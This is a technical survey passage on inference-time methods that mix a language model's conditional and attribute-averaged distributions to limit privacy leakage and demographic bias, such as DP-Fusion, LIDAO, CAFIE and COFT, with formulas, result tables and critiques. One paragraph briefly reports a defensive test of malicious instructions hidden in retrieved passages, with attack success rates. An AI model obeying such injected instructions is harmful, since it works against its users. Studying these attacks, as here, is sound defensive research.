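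For a text of $T$ tokens and a document with $k$ groups of sensitive words, such as names and dates, the guarantee is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{T}{\alpha-1}\log\left(\frac{k-1}{k}+\frac{1}{k}\,e^{4(\alpha-1)c}\right)+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha-1}$$

Adding or removing one group of words changes the probability of any set of output texts by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. The exponent here follows PMixED, which has $4\alpha\beta$ where Thareja and colleagues print $4\beta$. Their reported $\varepsilon$ values, from 16 to 66 for caps from 0.01 to 0.1, fit the PMixED form better.

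Even an $\varepsilon$ of 16 allows a factor of nearly nine million, so the formal guarantee for a long text is weak. Privacy loss adds up over tokens, so a longer text needs a tighter cap on each token to keep the same total. PMixED therefore fixes the number of predictions in advance. *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the program must then either stop after that number or accept a weaker guarantee with each further prediction. A one-token decision about an applicant avoids this problem.

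### Quality under the cap

Thareja and colleagues used the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 7B to paraphrase 100 European Court of Human Rights cases in which annotators had marked the personal information. Perplexity was 1.03 with the full document and 1.46 with the redacted one. With DP-Fusion it was 1.459 at a cap of 0.01 and 1.426 at 0.1, so the looser cap removed only about 8% of the increase caused by redaction. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, rated the paraphrases at the looser cap more informative than those from the redacted baseline 56% of the time.

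The choice of baseline made a much larger difference. An older method, DP-Decoding, blends the model's distribution with a uniform one over the whole vocabulary. With only a tenth of the weight on the uniform distribution, its perplexity was 3.96 and its output was partly garbled. DP-Fusion's output stays readable because its baseline, like the marginal in the mixing rule, is itself a competent language model's prediction.

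Further tests used looser caps and treated all the sensitive words as one group. On the court cases, the model answered multiple-choice questions about details in the text. On medical case reports, where 56% of the characters were private, the tests measured quality by similarity to the original. An attacker also tried to identify the hidden words among five candidates, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

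| Method | Correct answers, court cases | Attack success, court cases | Similarity, medical reports | Attack success, medical reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full document | 98% | 62.7% | 0.840 | 77.6% |
| Redacted document | 34% | 27.7% | 0.497 | 11.7% |
| DP-Fusion, c = 0.01 | 37% | 26.3% | 0.500 | 9.3% |
| DP-Fusion, c = 5 | 60% | 45.7% | 0.635 | 12.5% |
| DP-Fusion, c = 10 | 85% | 56.3% | 0.830 | 20.5% |

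On the medical data, a cap of 10 kept almost full quality, and the attack did no better than guessing. But the same cap protected very little on the court cases. Quality improved substantially only at caps of 5 and 10, which are more than twenty times the largest cap that would change anything in the hiring example.

### From privacy to fairness

The cap and the search work unchanged for fairness if the marginal replaces the redacted prompt's distribution. This is necessary because the model's answer to a redacted prompt may already favour one group.

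Fairness also requires comparing one group with another, while DP-Fusion's guarantee applies to the same prompt with and without the sensitive words. Flemings and colleagues state that two distributions within $c$ of the same baseline are within $4c$ of each other, but this is only approximately true at a single fixed order. With order 2 and a cap of 0.01, group B's blend in the hiring example is 0.0404 from group A's, slightly over the limit of 0.04. The ratio version has an exact limit of $e^{2c}$ and is easier to explain to an employer, so it seems the better choice for fairness.

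PMixED's guarantee holds only when the program samples from the whole blended distribution, so Flemings and colleagues exclude programs that always take the most likely token or sample only from the top few. The hiring example with 0.59 and 0.41 shows why a fairness guarantee needs the same condition.

The cap limits only the influence of marked words, because unmarked words appear in both prompts. Thareja and colleagues tested malicious instructions hidden in retrieved passages, marking the whole offending passage as sensitive. The attack succeeded 51.2% of the time without protection and never at caps of up to 1. But the best of three automatic taggers missed 3.9% of people's names in the court cases, and it did worse on identification codes. When that tagger chose the words, the attacker's average success rate was 51.2% against redaction and 38.3% against DP-Fusion at a cap of 0.01. Similarly,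 the cap would not limit the influence of an overlooked "she" in a résumé.

Quality should drop less when the goal is fairness, because a marginal still depends on the job and the applicant's record, whereas redaction removed the facts that the questions were about. This is only an expectation, since none of these papers tested a cap around a marginal.

### Weights from bias-sensitive words

An earlier rule ties the weight to the words that the model is about to produce. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, introduced A-INLP, which also takes an arithmetic mixture of two distributions. One is GPT-2's own. For the other, the program edits GPT-2's internal representation of the preceding text, removing the directions from which a simple classifier can predict the group. The weight on this debiased distribution at token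 $t$ is

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\sum_{v\in V'} p(v)\,b(v)}{\sum_{v\in V'} p(v)}$$

$V'$ contains the most likely next words that are also on a list of bias-sensitive words, $p(v)$ is GPT-2's probability for the word, and $b(v)$ is a bias score from 0 to 1. Liang and colleagues built the list by finding the direction that separates pairs such as "he" and "she" in a numerical map of word meanings, then collecting other words that lie far along it. The male words included "captain" and "president", and the female words included "midwife" and "socialite".

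The weight was meant to rise with the number of sensitive words among the likely ones, but the formula doesn't do that. Suppose that "captain" and "midwife" each have a probability of 0.1, and their bias scores are 0.4 and 0.6. The weight is then 0.5. If each word had a probability of 0.001, the weight would still be 0.5, because the formula divides by their total probability.

A-INLP nevertheless did well on the religion part of StereoSet, a test of whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences. The stereotype score, ideally 50, fell from 58.02 to 49.98, and the language ability score hardly changed (88.46 to 88.55). Applying the debiased distribution in full at every token gave a similar stereotype score but lowered language ability to 86.64. Human raters noticed less of a change. Their average fairness rating rose only from 3.93 to 4.00 out of 5, although the gap between ratings for different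 religions narrowed from 0.74 to 0.59.

Once the program had corrected the first sensitive word, the rest of the text was much less biased, even without further intervention. Thareja and colleagues similarly found that divergence tended to be highest early in a text. A rule that sets the weight at each token can apply most of its correction early.

For decisions about people, however, a word list is the wrong signal. "Yes" and "no" are not on such a list, so A-INLP would leave the 40-point gap in the hiring example unchanged. It would also correct "midwife" even in a model that uses the word equally often for men and women.

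### When a word needs correcting

LIDAO, from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LIDAO*, starts from a mathematical condition for leaving words alone. Let $g$ be the attitude of the finished text, for example positive or negative, and $a$ the group that the text mentions. Bias is the mutual information $I(g;a)$. It is zero if, at every token $x_t$ after a fixed start marker, at least one of these holds:

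$$I(g;x_t\,|\,x_{<t}) = 0 \quad\text{or}\quad I(a;x_t\,|\,x_{<t}) = 0$$

A word may therefore reveal something about the group or about the attitude, but not both. The condition takes the rest of the text into account, so a word that is neutral in itself can still need correcting. For example, if texts that begin with "She" usually turn out more negative than texts that begin with "He", the pronoun already carries information about both the group and the attitude.

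Yang and colleagues' earlier method tries to remove both kinds of information at every token. LIDAO estimates both and, in one variant, reduces only the smaller. In the other it minimises their product, which also acts mostly on the smaller one. The program temporarily adjusts a few of the model's parameters for this purpose, then combines the adjusted and original distributions in a geometric mixture:

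$$p_{\text{mix}} \propto p_{\text{adjusted}}^{\,\tau}\; p_{\text{original}}^{\,1-\tau}$$

The exponent $\tau$ is fixed. LIDAO thus chooses what to correct at each token but doesn't adapt the mixing weight.

The test used 175 pairs of prompts written to provoke toxic and biased text. With GPT-2, LIDAO reduced the difference in average sentiment between texts about men and texts about women from 4.41 to 0.32 on a scale of 100, while Yang and colleagues' method reduced it to 2.77. Perplexity rose from 22.2 to 27.5 with LIDAO and to 32.3 with Yang and colleagues' method. However, LIDAO increased the gap in toxicity from 9.35 to 9.88. With the larger model Falcon, LIDAO again reduced the sentiment gap more than Yang and colleagues' method but had slightly higher perplexity.

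Plain LIDAO can't handle an attribute that only the prompt states. A rejection that reads "no" mentions no group, so the condition holds automatically, whatever the model does with the applicant's sex. Liu, Wang and colleagues recognise the problem and prove a bound for it. If $a'$ is the group mentioned in the prompt and text together, then

$$I(g;a') \le I(g;a) + H(a'\,|\,a)$$

where $H(a'|a)$ is the remaining uncertainty about the group for someone who sees only the text. With two equally common groups and a one-word answer, that uncertainty is 1 bit. Mutual information can't exceed 1 bit in this case anyway, so the bound is no help. Their practical fix steers the model to name the group in its text, which suits stories better than decisions.

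### Correcting only some predictions

Kuzmin, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models*, use divergence to decide whether to correct at all. For each input $x_i$, their program computes the classifier's original distribution $p_i$ and a debiased one, $\hat p_i$, again by removing information about the group from the model's internal representation. The bias score is the KL divergence between the two:

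$$B_i = \sum_y p_i(y)\log\frac{p_i(y)}{\hat p_i(y)}$$

If the score reaches a threshold, $\hat p_i$ replaces $p_i$; otherwise $p_i$ is unchanged. The method therefore switches between the two distributions, with $\lambda$ in the mixing rule always 0 or 1.

The experiments tested the method on two tasks, classifying tweets as happy or sad and choosing between two occupations for each biography. The sensitive attribute was dialect (African American or Standard American English) for the tweets and sex for the biographies. The fairness score measures how similar the true-positive rates are across groups, and 100 is ideal. The table gives results for the balanced versions of both datasets, using the thresholds that worked best in validation.

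| Predictions corrected | Fairness, tweets | Accuracy, tweets | Fairness, biographies | Accuracy, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 71.9 | 89.7 | 92.4 |
| All | 77.6 | 73.0 | 74.8 | 63.8 |
| The least certain | 77.0 | 74.0 | 96.6 | 91.9 |
| Those with the highest KL score | 87.5 | 73.7 | 97.5 | 90.6 |

On tweets, KL divergence was clearly better than uncertainty at finding predictions to correct, while on biographies the two were about equal. Correcting every biography cut accuracy by almost 29 points, so selection helped partly by avoiding a poor debiased distribution. A marginal that keeps the rest of the prompt should reduce accuracy less, so selection would help less.

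A hard threshold can also treat two groups with the same record differently. In the hiring example, the KL divergence from the marginal is 0.132 bits for A and 0.117 for B. A threshold of 0.125 would correct only A. A's probability of yes would drop to 0.6, while B's would stay at 0.4. The cap avoids such jumps because its weight rises gradually from zero.

### Scaling the correction by attention

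Fair-CCD, from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fair-CCD*, doesn't average over the attribute. The program runs each prompt four times: once as it is, and once with each of three sentences in front. For predicting income, one sentence favours women ("Women are frequently recognized in high-earning professions"), one favours men and one is neutral. It combines the four sets of logits $\ell$ as

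$$\ell_{\text{neutral}} + a\,(\ell_{\text{women}} - \ell_{\text{men}}) + b\,(\ell_{\text{neutral}} - \ell_{\text{original}})$$

and turns the result into probabilities. The coefficients depend on attention, the network's internal weighting of the words in its input. A larger change in the share of attention on the sensitive words, relative to the neutral version, increases $a$. A larger change in the share on the other words increases $b$. The program then rescales the two so that they add up to 1.

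This rescaling makes the total strength of the correction the same for every input. Inputs where the extra sentences barely affect attention get as much correction in total as inputs where they change it completely, so there is no equivalent of $\lambda = 0$. Liu, Sun and colleagues describe the last term as a penalty for moving away from the original prediction, but because it has a plus sign, it moves the result further from the original.

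Even so, the results are strong. On the Adult census data, Fair-CCD reduced the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have high incomes from 13 to 28 percentage points across five open-weight models to between 0.2 and 9.1. Accuracy rose for every model, though three of the five stayed below the roughly 76% that always giving the same answer achieves on the full dataset. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants' records, gaps between racial groups fell from between 32 and 53 points to between 5 and 25. In a comparison using one model on COMPAS, fixed coefficients either left more bias or lowered accuracy, which is some evidence for adapting the coefficients to each input.

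Fair-CCD always pushes in the direction its user chose beforehand. For three of the models on Adult, it reversed the sign of the gap in true-positive rates. If a model already favours women, as many recent ones do in hiring, the same sentences would make the bias worse. Fair-CCD also needs access to the network's attention, so it can't be used with models that return only text or probabilities.

### Bias or a relevant attribute

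None of these signals can separate bias from a relevant attribute by itself. Suppose a doctor asks whether to discuss prostate screening with a 60-year-old patient, and the model's probability of yes is 0.9 for a man and 0.02 for a woman. The marginal, with equal shares, is 0.46. A cap of 0.2 requires weights of 0.78 for the man and 0.81 for the woman, both higher than in the hiring example, and the probabilities of yes become 0.56 and 0.38. The cap would harm this correct answer more than it would improve the biased hiring decision. A KL threshold would also select this question for correction, and extra attention to the word "female" can also be appropriate here.

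The marginal does solve the easier case, where something other than the sensitive attribute is a good reason to expect a word. Liang and colleagues give the example of "The man performing surgery on a patient is a", where "surgery" is a good reason to expect "doctor" and "man" is not. Both distributions are conditioned on "surgery", so it adds nothing to the divergence between them, and averaging over the person's sex preserves its effect. The difficulty remains when the sensitive attribute itself is a good reason to expect a word.

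A small divergence doesn't prove fairness either, because proxies left in the prompt, such as the gendered adjectives in Keita and colleagues' résumés, affect both distributions. An input can therefore get $\lambda = 0$ while the proxies still affect the output.

Before a program measures any divergence, someone therefore has to decide which questions should be answered without regard to the attribute. Demir and colleagues decided this for each pair of prompts, and Li and colleagues for each column. If each prompt were labeled this way, a program could apply a tight cap to hiring questions and no cap to screening questions.

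## Generating whole texts by averaging probabilities or logits

For a one-word answer, a program blends the conditional and marginal distributions once. For a letter or an explanation with hundreds of tokens, it can either blend them at every token or choose between complete texts, and the two methods give different results. It can also average logits instead of probabilities, which matters when the two distributions differ greatly.

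### Probabilities or logits

The mixing rule averages probabilities, which makes it an *arithmetic mixture*. A *geometric mixture* averages the logits with the same weights and turns the result back into probabilities. Softmax takes exponentials, so the weighted sum of logits becomes a product of powers. With $m$ for the marginal and $p$ for the conditional distribution,

$$g(y) = \frac{m(y)^{\lambda}\,p(y)^{1-\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} m(y')^{\lambda}\,p(y')^{1-\lambda}$$

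where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The choice of mixture makes little difference in the hiring example. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the geometric mixture gives A applicants a yes with probability 0.71 and B applicants 0.5, compared with 0.7 and 0.5 for the arithmetic mixture. The geometric mixture shrinks the gap in log-odds to exactly $1-\lambda$ of its original value and the gap in probabilities to approximately that fraction. The overall rate of yes rises slightly, from 0.6 to 0.605.

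The two mixtures differ sharply when a token is common in one distribution and very rare in the other. Suppose its probabilities are 0.5 and 0.0001, and the weights are equal. The arithmetic mixture gives the token a probability of 0.25. The geometric mixture nearly removes it, with a value of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.007$ that becomes about 0.01 after division by $Z$ (if the other tokens have the same relative proportions in both distributions). *When to Ensemble* (2025) uses this property when combining several models, to concentrate probability on tokens that all of them support.

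### What each mixture minimises

Each mixture is the best compromise between the two distributions under one direction of KL divergence. Let $a$ be the arithmetic mixture and $q$ any candidate compromise. Splitting the logarithm as in the proof of Proposition 4.1 gives

$$\lambda D(m\,\|\,q) + (1-\lambda) D(p\,\|\,q) = \lambda D(m\,\|\,a) + (1-\lambda) D(p\,\|\,a) + D(a\,\|\,q)$$

Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q = a$. With the divergences reversed, the two logarithms combine into one:

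$$\lambda D(q\,\|\,m) + (1-\lambda) D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{m(y)^{\lambda}p(y)^{1-\lambda}} = D(q\,\|\,g) - \log Z$$

Here the minimum is at $q = g$.

The direction of the divergence explains how each mixture treats rare tokens. $D(m\,\|\,q)$ becomes infinite if $q$ gives zero probability to anything that $m$ can produce, so the arithmetic mixture must be able to produce everything that either distribution can. $D(q\,\|\,m)$ becomes infinite if $q$ can produce something to which $m$ gives zero probability, so the geometric mixture can produce only what both distributions can. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for a family of averages that ranges from the smallest of the probabilities to the largest.

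With a true marginal, the geometric mixture can nearly veto words that are rare in the conditional distribution, but not stereotyped words that are common in it, because the marginal includes the stated group's distribution, weighted by the group's share. If men and women are equally common, a word with probability 0.5 for women has a marginal probability of at least 0.25. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the geometric mixture therefore can't reduce any word below 71% of its original probability, and the arithmetic mixture can't reduce it below 75%.

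Averaging logits does keep a word's probability low when the model uses the word almost only for the other group. If a word has probability 0.5 for men and 0.0001 for women, its marginal is 0.25. For a woman, averaging probabilities raises it to 0.125, while averaging logits raises it to only about 0.006. Averaging probabilities is therefore the better choice for giving women the words that men get. Blending logits with the output of a masked prompt can suppress a stereotyped word as well, because that output isn't an average over groups.

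A negative $\lambda$ strengthens the attribute's influence. At $\lambda = -0.5$, the hiring probabilities move away from the marginal, to 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B, and the gap grows from 40 points to 60. Mixing probabilities with a strongly negative $\lambda$ can produce impossible values (1.2 for A at $\lambda = -2$), but mixing logits always gives a valid distribution. Exaggerating a weak bias can help an auditor spot it. *Context Steering* (2024), a method for personalising answers by scaling the influence of added context, gives examples of this use.

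### Every token or the whole answer

Suppose the answer to the hiring question continues after the yes. The model adds "definitely" with probability 0.9 for group A and 0.3 for group B, and "perhaps" otherwise. The marginal probability of the complete answer "yes, definitely" is

$$0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.42$$

A program that averages over the groups separately at each token gets 0.6 for "yes" and 0.6 for "definitely", which makes 0.36.

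The results differ because the yes is evidence about the group. A accounts for 0.4 of the 0.6 probability of a yes, so after a yes A's distribution should count for two thirds of the average. That raises "definitely" to 0.7, and $0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$. In general, let $p_k$ be the distribution from version $k$ of the prompt and $w_k$ its weight in the mixture of whole answers. Dividing the probability of the text up to token $t$ by the probability of the text before it gives

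$$q(y_t\,|\,y_{<t}) = \sum_k w_k(t)\,p_k(y_t\,|\,y_{<t}), \qquad w_k(t) = \frac{w_k\,p_k(y_{<t})}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(y_{<t})}$$

This is Bayes' rule: each version's weight rises or falls according to how well it predicted the text so far. The mixing weight changes in the same way,

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda\,m(y_{<t})}{\lambda\,m(y_{<t}) + (1-\lambda)\,p(y_{<t})}$$

For an A applicant and a starting weight of 0.5, $\lambda$ falls to 0.43 after a yes and rises to 0.67 after a no. A program that keeps $\lambda$ fixed at every token therefore samples from a different distribution over answers.

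At $\lambda = 1$ both procedures give every group the same distribution of answers, but only the whole-answer version uses the true marginal. In this example, the true marginal is 0.289 bits from the original model, and the token-by-token average is 0.308 bits from it. The difference is small here, but it can grow with the length of the text.

Applying a geometric mixture token by token also gives a different distribution over texts than applying it to complete texts. A mixture over complete texts divides every text's weight by the same constant, so a text loses probability if it leads to a context where the two distributions disagree. The token-by-token mixture divides by a new normalizing constant $Z_t$ at every step. Because $Z_t$ is small where the distributions disagree, dividing by it restores the lost probability.

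Chan and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-2 and the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They multiplied the probabilities from the two prompts to find people who are both physicists and authors. The token-by-token product gave too much weight to completions such as "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." They compared each product's scores for 200 completions with GPT-2's probabilities after "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.958 for the whole-text product and 0.090 for the token-by-token one.

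Sampling from the whole-text product is hard because nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible texts. Chan and colleagues approximate it with sequential Monte Carlo, which extends several partial texts at once (ten in their main tests), reweights them as they grow, and replaces unpromising ones with copies of better ones. This takes much more computation than generating a single text. They tested the method on tasks such as maths problems and database queries, but not on bias.

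### How dependence builds up over a text

Small differences between groups at each token can add up to a large difference over a text. The chain rule for mutual information makes this precise:

$$I(s;\,y_1,\dots,y_T\,|\,x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(s;\,y_t\,|\,x,\,y_{<t})$$

No term is negative, so a longer text never reveals less about the group than its beginning did.

Suppose a model writes a text of 100 words, choosing each time between a warm and a neutral word, independently of its earlier choices. It picks the warm word with probability 0.6 for one group and 0.4 for the other. Blending at every token with $\lambda = 0.5$ narrows these probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45. The total variation between the groups is then 0.1 for a single word but about 0.68 over all 100, so a reader who counts the warm words could guess the group correctly 84% of the time.

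Mixing whole texts with the same $\lambda$ halves the total variation over the full text, from about 0.96 to 0.48, so the reader would be right 74% of the time. The guarantee of $1-\lambda$ holds for whole texts of any length, but with token-by-token mixing it covers only the next token, given the same preceding text.

Text already written can also reveal the attribute. If a program writes a reference letter for a woman and the first word is "She", every version of the prompt is then followed by text about a woman. The conditional and marginal distributions may then nearly agree on a stereotyped continuation, so changing $\lambda$ has little effect. Setting $\lambda = 1$ from the first word makes the choice of pronoun independent of the person's sex, so the pronoun will often be wrong. A practical program would have to leave pronouns uncorrected or avoid them, and correct the rest of the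 text.

### One coin toss per answer

The coin-toss version of the mixing rule extends easily to long texts. The program tosses once, before writing anything, to decide between the true group and a randomly chosen one, then generates the entire answer with that group in the prompt. This samples exactly from the whole-answer mixture without calculating the changing weights, and it works with a closed model that returns only text.

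The single toss also solves the problem with programs that always pick the likelier answer, which would otherwise accept every A applicant in the example and no B applicants. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the prompt contains the true group three times out of four, so A applicants get a yes 75% of the time and B applicants 25%. The gap falls from 1 to 0.5, as the rule guarantees, because the toss mixes final answers rather than their probabilities. The drawback is that the toss can decide an individual applicant's outcome.

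Tossing the coin again at every token gives the token-by-token mixture instead. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use this in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* to combine different language models with less computation. Choosing one model at random for each token has the same effect as sampling from the average of all their distributions, and only the chosen model has to run. If that model was skipped for several tokens, it processes them together in one pass. Generation was 1.78 to 2.68 times as fast as running all the models in sequence, with about the same accuracy. The equivalence fails if the program always takes the most likely token, because a randomly chosen model's most likely token may not be the most likely one under the average distribution.

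The same shortcut would work for two versions of a prompt, but it saves little compared with tossing once per answer, which also needs only one version at a time. Tossing at every token can also switch versions in the middle of an argument. No equally simple coin toss samples from the geometric mixture, so a program that uses it normally has to run both versions and access their logits.

Chan and colleagues point out that when whole answers are mixed, the chance of a correct answer is the weighted average of the chances under each version of the prompt. If a model solves a maths problem equally often whichever sex the prompt states, mixing doesn't change its accuracy. Whole-answer mixing also can't do better than the best version, whereas a geometric mixture can. In their experiments with pairs of prompts, mixtures that favour agreement usually beat the better prompt, except on multiple-choice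 questions.

### CAFIE

The first methods to compare a model's predictions for several versions of a prompt at each token didn't average those predictions. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) puts a sentence that invites bias before the prompt, such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender", and lowers the probability of every word that this sentence makes more likely. The method needs no list of groups, but it doesn't check what the model would have written about someone from another group.

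CAFIE, from Banerjee, Java and colleagues (2023), in *All Should Be Equal in the Eyes of Language Models*, makes that comparison. The program finds sensitive words in the prompt from a list and swaps them for words from other groups, for example "man" for "woman". For each token it subtracts the probability under a swapped prompt from the original probability $p$, and turns the difference $\Delta$ into a multiplier:

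$$W = 1 + \tanh(-\kappa\Delta)$$

The tanh function runs from −1 to 1, so the multiplier $W$ lies between 0 and 2. It is below 1 for tokens that the stated group makes more likely and above 1 for tokens that it makes less likely. With several swapped prompts, the program takes a weighted average of the multipliers, with more weight on larger differences. The final distribution puts a weight of 0.99 on the adjusted probabilities and 0.01 on the original ones.

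Banerjee and colleagues set $\kappa$ to about 1,000 because the probabilities of single words are often only a few thousandths. At that setting, a difference of 0.005 multiplies a token's probability by almost 0 or almost 2. Applied to the hiring example, CAFIE would reverse the bias instead of removing it, which can't happen with averaging. For an A applicant, yes is 40 percentage points more likely than under the swapped prompt, so its multiplier is 0. After rescaling, A applicants get a yes about 2% of the time and B applicants about 99%.

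CAFIE was less extreme on StereoSet, where the ideal scores are 50 for stereotypes and 100 for language:

| Model | Stereotype score, original | Stereotype score, CAFIE | Language score, original | Language score, CAFIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 60.42 | 55.85 | 91.01 | 86.95 |
| GPT-2 Large | 63.93 | 58.03 | 91.77 | 87.31 |
| Pythia (6.9 billion parameters) | 64.97 | 56.67 | 92.96 | 84.67 |

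The scores moved closer to 50, but the language score fell by 4 to 8 points. On CrowS-Pairs, a similar test with pairs of sentences, Pythia's score for gender overshot the ideal of 50, falling from 63.40 to 43.89.

Banerjee and colleagues also tried simpler rules with GPT-2 Large on the gender part of StereoSet. On a combined measure of fairness and language ability, with a maximum of 100, the original model scored 60.13, a plain average of the original and swapped distributions 65.52, their product 59.17 and CAFIE 77.32. StereoSet checks whether a model prefers "CEO" to "homemaker" after "He worked as a", so averaging's lower score than CAFIE's doesn't show that it gives men and women different probabilities. A model that treats both sexes identically can still prefer one of these words. The product is not quite a geometric mixture, because it multiplies the full probabilities instead of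 their square roots. CAFIE's score fell to 61.47 when the adjusted probabilities got all the weight instead of 99%.

### COFT step by step

COFT (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) blends logits at every token and then restricts which tokens the model can output. It needs no training, only access to the logits and a set of calibration texts. It works in three steps.

1. *Masked prompt.* A user's list or an automatic tagger marks the sensitive words, and the program replaces each of their tokens with a neutral one. This keeps the two prompts the same length. In one example, "Police stopped a Latino driver for a broken taillight", the program masks "Latino".
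2. *Logit blend.* The model runs on both prompts, each followed by the same text generated so far. The program averages the two sets of logits, usually with a weight of about 0.6 on the masked prompt, and turns them into probabilities.
3. *Token filter.* A token may appear only if its probability reaches a threshold both in the blend and under the masked prompt. The program samples from the blend among the permitted tokens. If there are none, it takes the most likely token in the blend.

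The example continues with the question "Who likely received a ticket?" The answer "the Latino driver" has a probability of 0.38 with the original prompt and 0.05 with the masked one. The blend lowers it to 0.12, whereas averaging the probabilities with the same weights would give 0.18. The filter then excludes this answer because its probability with the masked prompt is below the threshold of 0.06, and "the driver" becomes the most likely answer.

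The filter works poorly when the right answer depends on the group. If a prompt asks about a Jewish holiday and the program masks "Jewish", the masked prompt gives little indication of which holiday to name. Fayyazi and colleagues recognise this problem and let users exempt such words from masking.

To set the threshold, the program records the smaller of the two probabilities of the true next token at each position in held-out texts. It then picks a threshold that about 90% of these probabilities reach. This technique, *conformal prediction*, controls how often a set of candidates leaves out the right answer. Neighbouring positions share a threshold because each position alone would have too few examples.

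### What the coverage theorem promises

COFT's main theorem limits this miss rate. At each step, the permitted set contains the true next token with probability at least $1-\alpha$, which is 90% at the setting Fayyazi and colleagues chose. The guarantee requires the texts in use to be *exchangeable* with the calibration texts, meaning that shuffling the two together would make no statistical difference. In the paper's tests, the sets contained 89.3% of the true tokens, compared with 88% on prompts in a different style and 87% on different topics.

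The guarantee concerns keeping true tokens and does not ensure that biased ones are excluded. A filter that permitted the entire vocabulary would satisfy it. The true tokens also come from the calibration texts, so if those texts contain stereotypes, the guarantee covers stereotyped tokens too. The theorem also does not compare two groups. The blend still depends on the stated group at any $\lambda$ below 1, so two applicants with the same record can have different permitted sets.

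The 90% is also an average over prompts. The sets could miss the right token 5% of the time for one group and 15% for another without violating the theorem. Over a text of $T$ tokens, the guarantee weakens to $1-T\alpha$, which reaches zero after ten tokens at $\alpha = 0.1$. Fayyazi and colleagues state this limit and suggest calibrating on the worst score in each complete text to get a guarantee for the whole text.

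Exchangeability requires the calibration texts to come from COFT itself, with the same settings as in later use, but a text COFT has just generated has no independent "true" next token. The paper doesn't explain how to obtain one.

A separate result limits how far the blend can be from the masked distribution among the permitted tokens. Their total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$ divided by the threshold, where $D$ is their KL divergence in natural logarithms. Total variation distance can never exceed 1, so at a threshold of 0.06 this limit is informative only if $D$ is below about 0.007.

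It is unclear how strict the filter is. A threshold of 0.06 can permit at most 16 tokens, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Yet Fayyazi and colleagues report that the permitted sets contained 10.5% of the vocabulary on average. For LLaMA-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that would be over 3,000 tokens, which would require a threshold below 0.0003. Their worked examples may use a much higher threshold than their experiments.

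### COFT's results

Fayyazi and colleagues tested COFT on six open-weight models that are now old. The table shows the results for one of them, LLaMA-2-13B from 2023. BBQ consists of questions that invite a stereotyped answer, Utrecht is a hiring dataset and GSM8K contains school maths problems. The strongest competing method in the main comparison, DT-CD, filters tokens by toxicity and probability without using a masked prompt.

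| Method | Biased answers, BBQ | Parity gap, Utrecht | Gap, COMPAS | Accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.27 | 0.184 | 0.161 | 47.9% |
| DT-CD | 0.19 | 0.141 | 0.136 | 47.6% |
| COFT | 0.14 | 0.118 | 0.119 | 47.5% |

COFT nearly halved the share of biased answers on BBQ and cut the hiring gap by about a third, with almost no loss of maths accuracy. But the maths problems rarely depend on anyone's group, so the masked and original prompts should mostly lead to nearly the same predictions. Results for the newer Mistral-7B-Instruct were similar, with the share of biased answers falling from 0.24 to 0.12 and maths accuracy from 51.2% to 51.0%.

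Running a second prompt slowed generation by about 10%, from 120.4 to 108.2 tokens per second. Generation time rose by much less than 100% because the hardware processes both prompts together. Elsewhere the paper reports slowdowns of 10% to 25%, and 20% to 38% for prompts that state both sex and race. With those prompts, masking both attributes at once lowered the bias score to 0.11, compared with 0.24 when masking one at a time, while accuracy fell from 74.5% to 73.2%.

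An ablation, which removes parts of the method one at a time, suggests that the blend contributes more than the filter:

| Version, LLaMA-2-13B | Average bias | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 0.171 | 68.2% |
| Blend alone | 0.149 | 67.9% |
| Blend and filter | 0.129 | 68.0% |

Using the blend and the filter together gives 25% less average bias than the filter alone and 13% less than the blend alone. Fayyazi and colleagues describe the drop from 0.171 to 0.149 as the isolated gain from blending, but those are the scores for the filter alone and the blend alone, and the table has no row for the model with neither.

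The figure for the filter alone is also uncertain. Another table in the appendix gives a bias score of 0.196 and an accuracy of 67.0%, instead of 68.2%, for what should be the same configuration (LLaMA-2-13B with $\lambda = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.1$). With those figures, adding the blend would lower bias by 34% and raise accuracy by a point. The main results can't show which figure is right, because the paper doesn't explain how it combines its six bias measures. A plain average of the five for which lower is better gives 0.143 for the full method, not 0.129. The blend helps with either set of figures, but how much is unclear.

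The choice of $\lambda$ has a similar problem. One table gives 0.60 as the selected weight for LLaMA-2-13B, and another gives an average of 0.41 across tasks under the same selection rule. Anyone using the method would do better to choose the weight using their own data than to copy either number.

COFT also reduced bias more than neutralising the prompt did. On short biographies with LLaMA-2-7B, a measure of bias fell from 0.42 to 0.28 when a language model rewrote the prompt in neutral terms, and to 0.11 with COFT. If the masking is complete, the blend alone can't explain this difference, because a masked prompt already removes the stated attribute and the blend puts some of it back. The filter may explain it, or the rewriting may have left clues to the attribute in the text.

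Fayyazi and colleagues argue that COFT keeps correcting long texts even after a biased word appears, since it compares the two prompts again at every token. But both prompts are then followed by the same biased word, and if the model makes the same predictions for both, neither the blend nor the filter will change them. Their tests on news summaries and long answers don't resolve this. Toxic outputs fell by more than half, from 5.1% to 2.2% on the news summaries, but the tests didn't include comparisons between texts about different groups, where small differences per token would add up.

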